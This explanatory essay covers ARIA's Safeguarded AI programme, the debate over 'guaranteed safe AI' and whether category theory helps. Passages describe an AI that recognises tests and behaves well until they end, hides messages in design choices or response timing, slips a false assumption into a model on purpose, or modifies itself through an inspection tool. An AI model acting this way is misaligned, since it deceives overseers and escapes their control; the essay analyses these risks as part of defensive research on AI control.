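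When Ammann took over, ARIA said there were no changes to the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. This doesn't settle the matter either, because ARIA was announcing a change of director, while Baez was describing an earlier change of plan. The seven closed projects don't show whom Dalrymple released, since some may have reached the end of their contracts. They include Zanasi's work on string diagrams and Kosoy's on learning theory, so ARIA doesn't seem to have singled out category theory for cuts. Master's Glasgow project was closed too, although Baez had named Master among the people who would stay involved. Baez's claim that most teams were released is plausible, but the main evidence for it is his own account.

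### Late 2026

The most interesting new software was a set of working demonstrations of AI-assisted data modelling. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, an essay from the CatColab project that Topos also posted in September 2026, describes them. It argues that language models tend to make the easiest change, even if it undermines the assumptions behind a program or spreadsheet. A stricter modelling language can catch some of these mistakes, as long as people can change it when it gets in their way.

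The example uses American flight data in three tables. A return trip from Boston to Seattle that changes planes in Denver each way is one "ticket", with two "markets" (out and back) and four "coupons" (the individual flights). The data record the ticket for each coupon directly, but one can also find it by looking up the coupon's market and then the market's ticket. The two routes should agree:

$$\text{coupon} \to \text{market} \to \text{ticket} \;=\; \text{coupon} \to \text{ticket}.$$

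A user can add this equation to the database layout, and a type checker then tests it on every row. If it holds, the direct column is redundant and the user can delete it. A language model can suggest more rules, such as "every ticket has at least one market". Many of its suggestions pass the check, but some don't. The model can also reorganise the tables, for example by moving airport details into their own table, and category theory provides a way to move the data to the new layout.

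This is a small version of the arrangement ARIA wants, in which a trusted program checks what an untrusted AI proposes. The checker can verify that a rule holds for the flights in the file, but a person has to judge whether it ought to hold for next year's flights. Ink & Switch presented the underlying technology as still in development.

Other parts of the plan were further behind. When the Topos Institute advertised for more software engineers in Oxford on 9 November, it had not announced a numbered release of CatColab since June. The categorical core seems to have had no public release by early December. Patterson (2026), in *Call for applications*, described the book on DOTS as still "in preparation" on 23 November, so the thesis due in September probably had no finished public version.

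Patterson was advertising for a mathematician to fill a more basic gap. The assume-guarantee rules in DOTS worked for Moore machines, which send signals to one another, while CatColab joins models by letting them share variables. The rules suit a chain of tanks where water only runs downhill. But if a level pipe connects two tanks, water flows towards the one with lower pressure, so neither tank is always upstream, and the models of the tanks and the pipe must share variables for pressure and flow. Patterson wanted rules for proving that the water in such a system never rises too high, in a form that programmers could eventually build into CatColab.

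## Whether guarantees about a world model make AI safe

A certificate for a power grid or a factory helps only if people can learn enough about the real system from a proof about its model. Alignment researchers have argued about this since at least 2023, and the approach has been called "guaranteed safe AI" since 2024. The two main criticisms are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a forum essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann, who later became director of Safeguarded AI, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

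### The case for guarantees

Supporters first argue that testing has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, but only while other people drive as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. A capable AI system could also recognise a test and behave well until it ended. A proof covers every situation the model allows, including those no tester would have thought of.

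Other industries already meet higher safety standards than AI does. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theory of civil engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They wanted developers of dangerous AI systems to be required to show comparable safety.

Supporters also thought a world model could be easier to understand than the AI system, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Writing down the model makes its assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and testing often relies just on the assumption that future inputs will resemble current ones. The case for explicit assumptions is probably the supporters' best argument, because they would be useful even if many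 of the proofs were never produced.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro went further and called provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will look for and exploit every weakness. If he is right, people badly need such proofs, but they may still be unable to get them.

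### The gap between the model and the world

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. They had no proof about the descent, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

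A small calculation shows how much this gap can matter. Suppose a certificate proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most 0.001. The model may differ from reality by up to 0.05 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Harm is one such event, so

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + 0.05 \le 0.051.$$

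The guaranteed upper bound on risk has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, and a better proof would hardly lower it. If the certified risk were one in a million, the real bound would still be just over 0.05. Halving the model error instead would bring it down to 0.026.

Somebody also has to justify the 0.05. Records of a grid run by human operators may not be enough, because an AI controller could take the grid into states that the operators always avoided. An AI that searches hard for plans that score well in the model may also favour plans that the model overrates.

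Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A controller that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

For a controller that acts once a minute, with $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 87% for a day and 36% for a week. To reach 99.9% for a year, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 1 in 500 million. The true figures may be higher because many errors in a model do no harm, but a company that wants to promise more than the bound has to know which errors are harmless.

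Ammann's main reply is that a model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It doesn't need the exact temperature or a full description of the system's initial state, which Dickson had thought would be impossible to collect. If a credal set contains the true distribution, any bound that holds for every distribution in the set also holds in reality.

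This is correct, but engineers need to know something about how their model might be wrong. If they know only that the error is at most 0.05, they can put every distribution within that distance into the set, and the worst of them gives 0.051 again. They can do better if they know, for example, that the model is unreliable about when the wind will pick up but that this timing can't cause a blackout.

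The disagreement is most concrete for DNA synthesis machines, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers had simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answered that one needn't predict the illness to show that a virus can't infect people. A checker could instead compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

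Ammann's test is far more practical than simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, with no need for a viral protein to get it inside. Being overcautious about one danger doesn't protect against another that the modellers left out. In Omohundro's more modest version, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine sticks to the list. That seems much more achievable, but it leaves the board with the hard biology of deciding which sequences are safe.

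Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, thought this was the general pattern. Defining a world model and proving things about it had only moved the problem of safety "around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Anyone who builds a world model has to make such a list, so the two activities don't really compete, but the list alone takes much less mathematics.

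Part of the dispute is about the word "guaranteed". Dickson thought most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper allows a specification to contain probabilities, so the guarantee is a limit on the risk. Omohundro added that every engineering discipline has precise models of its domain. Dickson had already granted that engineers use such models, but as a source of estimates. Hatfield-Dodds approved of monitoring a system after deployment but called it "entirely pointless" if one had a guarantee. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can show when the model no longer fits. But most people would expect something called a guarantee to need less supervision. One commenter who works on the approach agreed that the name was a misnomer if proofs are only one of several layers of protection.

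Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and had bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce at least three copies of a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked by the end of 2026. A lock is a good test because it is small and physical, and defining "picked" is a large part of the work.

### Harms that pass through people

Dickson asked what it would take to prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone. The user might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller can't tell whose minds to include in the world model. The definition of misinformation is also unclear, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

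Ammann largely concedes this. Ammann thinks the approach is not promising for chatbots and works best in fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The models can include people if their individual choices average out, as the electricity use of a million households roughly does.

Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when the question is whether guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of powerful AI in general when it is whether guarantees are important. Hatfield-Dodds admitted that these were often different advocates. The complaint is fair against the claim that provable safety is the only path to controlled AI. It has less force against Ammann, who claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

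Requiring proof that an AI system is safe under every human behavior on a list can easily rule out too much. Suppose the system advises the operators of a power grid. If the list includes operators doing the opposite of what the system recommends, hardly any advice will pass, but anyone who leaves that behavior out has to explain why it could never happen.

It can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Nobody can define in pixels what counts as a pedestrian, but engineers can formalise a rule that a car must not hit one. This leaves the world model with the difficult task of relating the camera's pixels to the positions of real people. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research noted that guaranteed safe AI requires solving "ontology" but not "ELK", the problem of finding out what an AI system really believes. Solving ontology means connecting the terms in a specification,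 such as "person" or "harm", to the right things in the world. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are an attempt at part of this problem.

An AI system might also influence people through the designs it submits. Suppose a controller has 1,000 settings, each with two safe values. The AI's choices can then carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters to whoever reads the design. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution qualifies. The AI can then either submit it or decline, which conveys one bit. If this is too hard to prove, the operators could limit the number of solutions the AI can choose from. With 16 solutions, each answer carries at most four bits.

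Most engineering problems have many good answers, so somebody would have to add a tie-breaking rule. Proving that no other design wins under that rule could be much harder than proving that the chosen design is safe. A commenter on Ammann's post also pointed out that an AI system could send signals through its response time. The commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than a certain number of bits, but nobody knows that number.

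### The cost of proofs

Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the problem simpler, but the conclusions might not apply to the real program. Ammann largely agreed and replied that guaranteed safe AI doesn't need proofs about models of that size, only about the solutions they submit. A solution such as a grid controller might itself contain a neural network, but a much smaller one.

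Engineers can also make proofs cheaper by verifying less. In an arrangement that Ammann describes, the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which a simpler backup can rescue it. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second and has a backup controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

If the monitor checks two seconds ahead and the car doesn't speed up, the main controller can keep control as long as the nearest stationary obstacle is more than 80 metres away. The proof is short because it doesn't have to show that the neural network driving the car will never make a mistake, but it still depends on the model of the road. On ice, the brakes might manage only 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 200 metres to stop.

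Dickson expected AI to help find proofs. But modelling and specification were harder, and Dickson thought major help with those would come only from superintelligent AI, if at all, which would be too late.

AI has since become much better at finding proofs. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. That November, Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI was less successful at writing formally verified code, succeeding 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% of the time in Rust and 27% in Lean.

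These results greatly weaken the objection that finding proofs takes too much expert labour. They don't show that AI can find a proof whenever a gatekeeper needs one, since most attempts in Rust and Lean still failed in Tegmark's 2025 figures. Engineers have one advantage over mathematicians, because they can replace a controller that is hard to verify with one that is easier to verify. Some difficulties remain however good the AI is at mathematics. For example, the calculation needed for exact bounds grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities.

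The other objections are mostly unaffected. In the earlier example, the bound on real harm would still be 0.051 even if the proof took no effort. A grid company also has to decide what to prove and whether its model is good enough, whereas a mathematical conjecture usually comes with an agreed statement. ARIA expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and it is funding tools to help people audit them. AI can help here too, for example by finding a case that satisfies one draft specification but not another. But the evidence that it can build a reliable model of a messy physical system is much weaker than the evidence that it can prove theorems.

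### Whether developers would wait for a proof

A developer who can deploy an AI system without a certificate may see little reason to wait for one. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that explicit, verified software would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't be stable either, because a user could turn it into an agent with a short loop of code that queries it for the best next action, has a robot carry that out and repeats.

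Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that later AI systems would take less work to verify, because a company could reuse a specification and a world model, whereas it has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system. They also compared certificates to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible, since rivals who don't trust each other could each check a proof for themselves.

Dickson pointed out that someone who checks a proof must also know that it describes the machine in question. A buyer can't easily confirm that every circuit matches the design, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. Some of that technology exists, but in 2026 ARIA still listed the problem as needing further work.

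Nobody has shown that the developers of the most capable systems would accept a gatekeeper. ARIA's own shift towards uses that don't depend on international agreement supports the sceptics on this point. For example, a water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected whether or not anyone else installs one.

One participant in the discussion of Ammann's post thought better software security would be great but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the two are connected, because a hostile state could steal a powerful model from a company with weak security. This is a good reason to fund secure software, but it is a smaller claim than the original one. Verified firewalls protect people from some of what a dangerous AI system might do, but its developer can still run it without a gatekeeper. A third commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work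 AI could do under formal guarantees. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge how much a developer would give up by accepting those guarantees.

### Checking an AI's output and aligning the AI

Verification by a gatekeeper checks whether a particular output meets a specification, whereas alignment concerns what the AI system that produced it is trying to do. An AI system that would cause a blackout if it got the chance could still produce a fully verified grid controller, and the controller's certificate wouldn't make the AI system safe to use for anything else.

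Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to get useful work out of a contained AI system, not a way to change the system's goals. Ammann also says the system must not be capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles just by thinking, because a proof based on known physics might not cover them.

Although the AI system doesn't need to be aligned in principle, its alignment matters in practice because ARIA wants AI to help write the models and specifications as well as search for proofs. Suppose an AI assistant is drafting a model of two power lines that each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on 0.01% of days. If storms cause half of each line's failures and always bring down both lines, both fail on at least 0.5% of days, which is at least fifty times as often. An assistant that wrote "independent" into the model, by mistake or on purpose,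 would make a dangerous plan look safe. The proof checker wouldn't detect the false assumption, so a person would have to find it.

In its 2026 thesis, ARIA assumes that AI can speed up formal methods without anyone having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that how much people can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA therefore continues to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and asks whether it should assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

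Dalrymple himself has moved towards alignment work. After he left as director, he told The Cognitive Revolution about his new work on what character an AI system should have. He finds current models more aligned than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The article cautions that the hardest part of the problem remains untouched, because these models aren't yet really superhuman.

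Reviews of the field treat guaranteed safe AI as a small and unproven area. Arb Research listed five outputs for it in the year to November 2025, compared with 22 for AI control, which also tries to get useful work from AI systems that people don't trust. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* (2026), adapted from a note for French officials, counts Safeguarded AI among the "safe by design" programmes and calls it substantial, with an estimated 50 full-time mathematicians and software engineers. It also says it is still speculative whether any of these programmes will produce a satisfactory solution. It describes them as attempts to change either the opacity of AI systems or the way companies train them. That doesn't fit the original version of Safeguarded AI well, because Dalrymple's gatekeeper was meant to work even if the AI system behind it stayed opaque and was trained in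 the same way.

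## What researchers say category theory itself adds

Category theory could be useful even if guarantees about world models never make AI safe. Epidemiologists, for example, could build good models in CatColab even if nobody ever built a gatekeeper. The guarantees could also work without category theory, because a gatekeeper could check the battery certificate using only probability theory.

In October 2025 a master's student posted a professor's question to an online forum for category theorists. In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI*, Pierre R (2025) asked whether anyone had used theorems from category theory to prove something non-trivial about AI that would have been impossible, or much harder, to prove by other means, or whether category theory mainly gives shorter descriptions of things people already understand. The professor is a category theorist herself,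 so she probably wasn't looking for a reason to dismiss the subject. Four people replied and none named such a result, though one suggested looking at slides from that year's applied category theory conference. A short forum thread is weak evidence, but these people might well have known of an example.

### Theorems, software and the cost of learning

Some researchers believe that category theory supplies definitions and theorems that other mathematics would miss. In *An attempt to explain category theory to biologists in 15 minutes*, Spivak (2026) called it "the math of math". He described each branch of mathematics as a way to account for something that happens repeatedly. Arithmetic accounts for flows of money, for example, and geometry for distances on a map. Category theory would then account for patterns that recur across mathematics. The Topos Institute had a similar hope for AI safety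 in 2021, when it argued that agency and control still lacked good mathematical abstractions. In *Category theory is just a language*, Nicodemus (2023) wrote that some outsiders think the subject is only a language, while most people on the category theorists' forum probably think it has mathematical content of its own.

Ryan Wisnesky, who runs a company that applies category theory to data, told Pierre R that category theory "just applies" to compositional systems, as group theory does to symmetric ones. But he added that people often don't need it because they are clever enough to find another way. Twenty years ago, database theorists worked out whether various logic programming languages were closed under composition without thinking of it as category theory.

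Baez gave a more modest defence in the same discussion. He finds that the usefulness of categories is often "less about theorems and more about using them as part of a software ...", and that the theorems often just show that the software makes sense. In StockFlow, for example, a modeller can glue two diagrams together and trust the resulting equations without reading the proof that gluing and translation can happen in either order. LocalCharts' *Category Theory is like Java* likewise presents category theory as a dependable, rather boring technology that lets people "prove once, apply anywhere", much as Java lets them write a program once and run it anywhere.

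Sceptics think that much of applied category theory restates what people already know in a language that takes a long time to learn. In *Category theory for data science*, the mathematician John D. Cook doubted most claims of useful applications. He repeated Colin McLarty's joke that Jean-Pierre Serre created some concise tools, which Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues then "simplified" into thousands of pages of category theory. Cook granted that Grothendieck put those pages to good use, but thought most people would have a better chance with Serre's versions. He was more hopeful about CQL, a category-based language for databases, partly because its website made modest claims. Cook later quoted Qiaochu Yuan in *The mythology of category theory* (2026). Yuan thinks category theory is straightforwardly useful for some purposes, such as streamlining proofs, but is surrounded by a "mythology"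 of wishful thinking.

Baez and Cook are not very far apart. Both accept that the tools can work, and what remains is mostly a question about whether they save enough effort to justify learning them. A rough count shows when they might. Suppose people use $k$ kinds of model and want to prove $m$ general facts about each one, such as that wiring a system in two stages gives the same result as wiring it in one. Working separately, they need $km$ proofs. With a general framework, they need $m$ general proofs and $k$ checks that each kind of model fits the framework, so the framework saves work if

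$$k + m + L < km,$$

where $L$ is the cost of learning it, measured in proofs. With five kinds of model and four facts, and ignoring $L$, the framework needs nine pieces of work instead of 20. With one kind and one fact, it needs two instead of one. If learning the framework takes as much effort as 100 proofs, then even 11 kinds of model and 11 facts are not quite enough (122 against 121), while 12 of each are (124 against 144).

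These numbers are only illustrative, since real proofs vary a lot in difficulty. But they suggest why an epidemiologist with one working model sees little to gain, while people running a programme to connect power grids, supply chains and weather see much more. Software also helps, because a few developers can take on $L$ for everyone else. For repeat uses of a single kind of model, the older methods will usually take less work.

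Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that Safeguarded AI now expects many users of its tools to be AI systems, which can learn abstract mathematics far more easily than a busy engineer can. But AI systems can also write the 20 separate proofs with little effort, so a framework that avoids them saves less work. The people who audit the results seem most likely to keep benefiting from the framework, since they could read one general statement instead of many special ones.

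### The results without category theory

Readers can also use the professor's question to test the research that donors and ARIA supported, by asking whether someone could have stated and proved each result as easily without category theory.

| Result | Without category theory | What category theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite factored sets and natural latents | Yes, with sets and probabilities | Perhaps a version for other kinds of uncertainty |
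| Cartesian frames | Yes, for the theorem about control and observation | An exact way to compare agents and define subagents |
| Beliefs of a good regulator | Yes, with sets | A form of Bayes' rule that covers both possibilities and probabilities |
| Certificates for joined systems, including Lyapunov functions | Yes, for one kind of system at a time | A common format and reusable certificates for wiring |
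| Imprecise probability with named unknowns | The method, yes; its proven limits, probably not as easily | A precise account of what any compositional version can do |
| DOTS | Only for one kind of system at a time | General theorems that cover many kinds |
| CatColab's search for feedback loops | Yes, with a short program | The same code for several kinds of diagram |

DOTS does best on this test. Anyone can check by hand that a simplified room and controller behave like the detailed ones. But stating the same fact for Moore machines, Petri nets and differential equations together requires listing the rules that their interfaces, connections and maps share, and that list would look very much like a double category. This is partly by design, because the theorem is about ways of modelling systems, and a theory of composition unsurprisingly helps to state it.

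In their work on imprecise probability, Liell-Cock and Staton prove that nobody can usefully add further equations between programs. This result shows designers of modelling languages which improvements not to look for. A programmer can name the unknown choices and calculate the worst case without category theory, but the proof would be hard to give without a precise definition of "compositional".

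The test is harsh because it covers only the finished result. For example, the categorical work on controllers may have helped Virgo and colleagues find their good regulator theorem, even though they could then explain it with ordinary sets. People also rarely judge other mathematics this way. They consider calculus useful even though many theorems that students learn with it have elementary proofs.

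Still, none of these results is a theorem about a trained AI system that people could prove only with category theory. James Deikun told Pierre R that there probably weren't any important results of that kind, but blamed the state of AI more than category theory. He wrote that hardly any theoretical results apply to the systems people use in practice, because engineers build them by "vibe-guided experimentation". He therefore thought the absence was very little evidence about whether category theory could be essential to important results in future. His argument is reasonable, but it gives no evidence that category theory has that potential.

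Capucci, who has ARIA funding, described the programme's mathematics in similar terms in an August 2025 comment to Baez. Capucci said that much of it combines existing techniques, such as model checking, program verification and Baez's methods for joining open systems, and that the new part is mostly "doing all of it at once".

### What alignment researchers have written

Most alignment researchers seem to have published nothing about category theory, for or against. Even the main critics of guaranteed safe AI concentrated on world models, specifications and the effort that proofs require. The lack of published opinions is not evidence of approval or rejection, since a researcher who trains and tests language models may never have had a reason to consider category theory.

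One of the clearest endorsements is a forum comment by Dalrymple, who posts as davidad. He was replying to *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022), which proposes combining many partial safety methods, as companies do with cryptographic ones. Nardo posted it on 19 December, the day before Dalrymple published the first draft of his own plan. Dalrymple gave "strong support" to defining something like dependent type signatures for the components of an AI system and joining those components with wiring or string diagrams. A type signature states what a component takes in and gives out, and a dependent one can include conditions on the values, such as "a whole number below 9,000". Dalrymple suggested doing this with a double-categorical systems theory such as Myers's.

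In a further comment, Dalrymple said the same mathematics would be useful for modelling the world, because the world is made of things that have their own states and interact mostly with what is near them. He also pointed to work by Martti Karvonen and Anne Broadbent, who used category theory to formalise when cryptographic methods stay secure in combination. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, but cryptographers start from exact definitions of security, and alignment researchers don't yet have an equally good definition of a safe AI system.

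Nardo's own attempt at a rule shows how far the notation can get without one. Let $p$ be a safety method, let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be two existing combinations of methods, and let $D$ be a wiring diagram that adds $p$ to a combination. Nardo proposed that

$$D \circ (A_1 \otimes p) \succ A_1 \;\Rightarrow\; D \circ (A_2 \otimes p) \succeq A_2.$$

Here $\succeq$ means "has all the safety guarantees of", and $\succ$ means "has all the safety guarantees of, and at least one more". Under the formula, a method that helps in one combination never does harm in another. Nardo offered this as a rule of thumb and expected exceptions. For example, a tool that lets people inspect and adjust an AI's internal state is useful, unless the AI gains access to it and uses it to modify itself. The formula makes the claim clear, but one has to know about AI to see why it can fail.

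Wentworth objected to the whole proposal on the grounds that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same hard cases. If three methods each fail in 10% of cases and their failures are independent, all three fail together in only 0.1% of cases. If they all fail in the same cases, the combination still fails in 10%, and the two extra methods add nothing. A wiring diagram can show how the methods connect, but somebody has to find out which cases make them fail. Charlie Steiner made a related point with a comparison to nuclear fusion, where combining the features of twenty designs that don't work doesn't produce a working reactor.

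Another commenter, beren, liked category theory as a tool for thinking but was sceptical of using it to prove safety. A type-checker can confirm that a function returns a whole number, beren wrote, but can't guarantee that the number is below 9,000, and alignment needs guarantees more like the second. Others correctly replied that dependent types can guarantee such a bound, and Dalrymple had asked for dependent types. But no type system will turn "doesn't deceive its users" into a precise condition like "below 9,000".

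Agent foundations researchers have more reason to be interested in category theory, because their job is to find the right definitions. The essay *Agent foundations* says people in the field are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Category theory offers them many candidates, but it also makes it easy to build an elegant theory around the wrong one, and the field has few experiments that would reveal the mistake.

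Interest in using category theory for alignment seems to be growing. In March, a forum user called Moby-Dick (2026) asked in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* who else was doing so. Jonty Male replied that agent foundations researchers were increasingly using "a lot of tools" from applied category theory, including in work on natural latents and infra-Bayesianism. Baez recommended Safeguarded AI, but cautioned that it is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". He also thought that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory were involved in the programme, which would mean that much of the apparent interest comes from a single source of funding.

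### Talks, citations and jobs

Other signs of uptake are modest. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI has hosted a talk by Kris Brown on how category theory could help make AI systems interpretable and adaptable. In March 2026, Male mentioned that people at an ongoing conference were discussing Baltieri and colleagues' paper on the beliefs of controllers. The 2024 paper that applies Cartesian frames to simulations is one of the few from outside the circle of category theorists to build on any of this work.

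Category theorists have had more success in finding jobs. "Applied category theorists are flocking to AI, because that's where the money is", Baez wrote in February 2025. His list of employers included the groups that ARIA funds and Wisnesky's company, Conexus AI, which also uses its methods to check the output of language models. SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology start-up, employed Tai-Danae Bradley, who has applied category theory to language. VERSES had hired Marco Perin as well as Smithe. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include the safety team of any leading AI company. It suggests that private employers wanted better AI products more than alignment research.

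Hiring category theorists is also poor evidence that a company believes in the theory. Baez says that Symbolica's founder, George Morgan, started with a different mathematical approach and was never fully convinced by category theory, even after it helped the company raise $30 million. After repeated disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing it publicly, so only part of the story is known.

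Some newer work is closer to the AI systems people now use. In March 2026, Baez and Waites introduced a "plumbing calculus" for coordinating groups of language-model agents. William Waites, who designed it, treats each agent as a component that keeps a state, and joins agents with channels that carry particular types of message. This could make it easier to see how a team of agents fits together. But, as with Smithe's typed policies, a message of the right type can still contain bad advice.

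### Whether outside demand is co-opting category theory

The new jobs and grants have worried some mathematicians. In September 2025, Baez (2025) started a discussion of the essay *Category Theory is Being Co-Opted*, by the nonprofit Holon Labs, under the same title. Holon Labs argued that demand for useful tools gradually changes what mathematicians work on, and that a culture that values mathematics for what it can do neglects philosophical questions even though nobody suppresses them. Holon Labs also complained that mathematicians had adopted the diagrams of category theory while keeping set theory as their foundation.

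Few of the mathematicians who replied found the essay's argument convincing. Daniel Gratzer pointed out that category theory's founders had concrete problems in algebra and topology in mind, and he thought the essay was nostalgic for a past that mostly never existed. Mike Shulman said category theory organises mathematics from the top down, so it complements a foundation such as set theory instead of competing with it. He would celebrate "co-opting" if it just meant that other people use the ideas in their own work. David Michael Roberts didn't expect everyone in category theory to switch to applied problems, because the applied work was becoming a subfield of its own. He thought it would either produce something valuable to people who don't care about category theory or remain an intellectual curiosity.

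Baez noticed that the essay was also a request for donations, which weakened its argument, but he was more sympathetic than most. He accepted that users influence mathematics, as they always have, but worried that category theory was becoming "just another tool for making rich and powerful people more rich and powerful". He felt that big business and the military were already co-opting it in this way.

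Safeguarded AI supports part of Holon Labs' argument, because demand did influence the mathematics. The programme's theorists treated bounds on uncertain probabilities as a critical problem, and ARIA paid for theorems about them. Some of the resulting mathematics was good, and there is no clear sign that the funding displaced more philosophical work. ARIA also funded a project called Philosophical Applied Category Theory.

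Applied category theory struggles to find users. Capucci told Wolchover in 2026 that "we're underdogs and nobody likes us" is "a bit true". The worry about a takeover still makes sense because the funders are not the intended users. An agency can pay for a general modelling language long before any engineer wants to learn it, which gives the agency more influence over the theory than the engineers have.

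### Whether to take part

Baez decided not to join Safeguarded AI, although some of its mathematics came from him. He dislikes fashionable topics and thinks AI in general mainly serves people who are already rich and powerful. In the Azimuth post *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regretted not saying in the interview that AI wastes energy and that companies hope to use it to lay people off.

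Baez was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety instead of on making AI more powerful. But in August 2025 he pointed out that they could also measure biodiversity, help epidemiologists or stay out of applied work altogether. However, a method flexible enough for epidemiology can also be used for AI. His team uses his work on joining open systems for disease models, and the same work helped to inspire DOTS. He was reluctant to develop powerful mathematics and "let history sort out what it gets used for", which seemed to him like avoiding responsibility. He wavered between trying to steer such mathematics towards good uses and avoiding it, but working only on something safe and beautiful, like the mathematics of music, also felt like shirking.

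Capucci agreed that nobody can prevent misuse, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that category theorists work at too general a level to ever rule out harmful applications, so the best they can do is encourage good ones and be politically active. He thought retreating to an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society has given them. He expected the programme to do more good than harm, partly because better control of electricity grids would help the move to clean energy.

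Neither position gives mathematicians much control over how others later use their work. Baez's own example shows that choosing a harmless application doesn't keep the mathematics out of AI. But Capucci's argument doesn't show that taking part is better than working on something else, because a mathematician who spends five years on disease models has still contributed to disease modelling, whatever other people do with the theorems. His case therefore depends on how likely Safeguarded AI is to succeed, and he had an obvious interest in thinking that it would.

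Others thought the choice shouldn't be left to individuals. Julian Rohrhuber compared category theorists in AI with the nuclear physicists who campaigned for arms control after the Second World War. He thought their responsibility was unusually concrete because AI is part of a kind of arms race. Joe Moeller said that pure mathematicians like to believe their work is at least 50 years from any application, but that people in the US defence department may already be reading it. He thought it irresponsible not to know this, but saw no way for academics alone to stop misuse. Morgan Rogers replied that academics could at least campaign over who controls research funding.

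Baez was ten minutes' walk away when the programme met in Edinburgh in November 2025. He wrote on Azimuth that it felt funny to see so much of his mathematics go into a project he had no part in, but that he was "happier just watching". He was going to talk to Myers the next day about particle physics.
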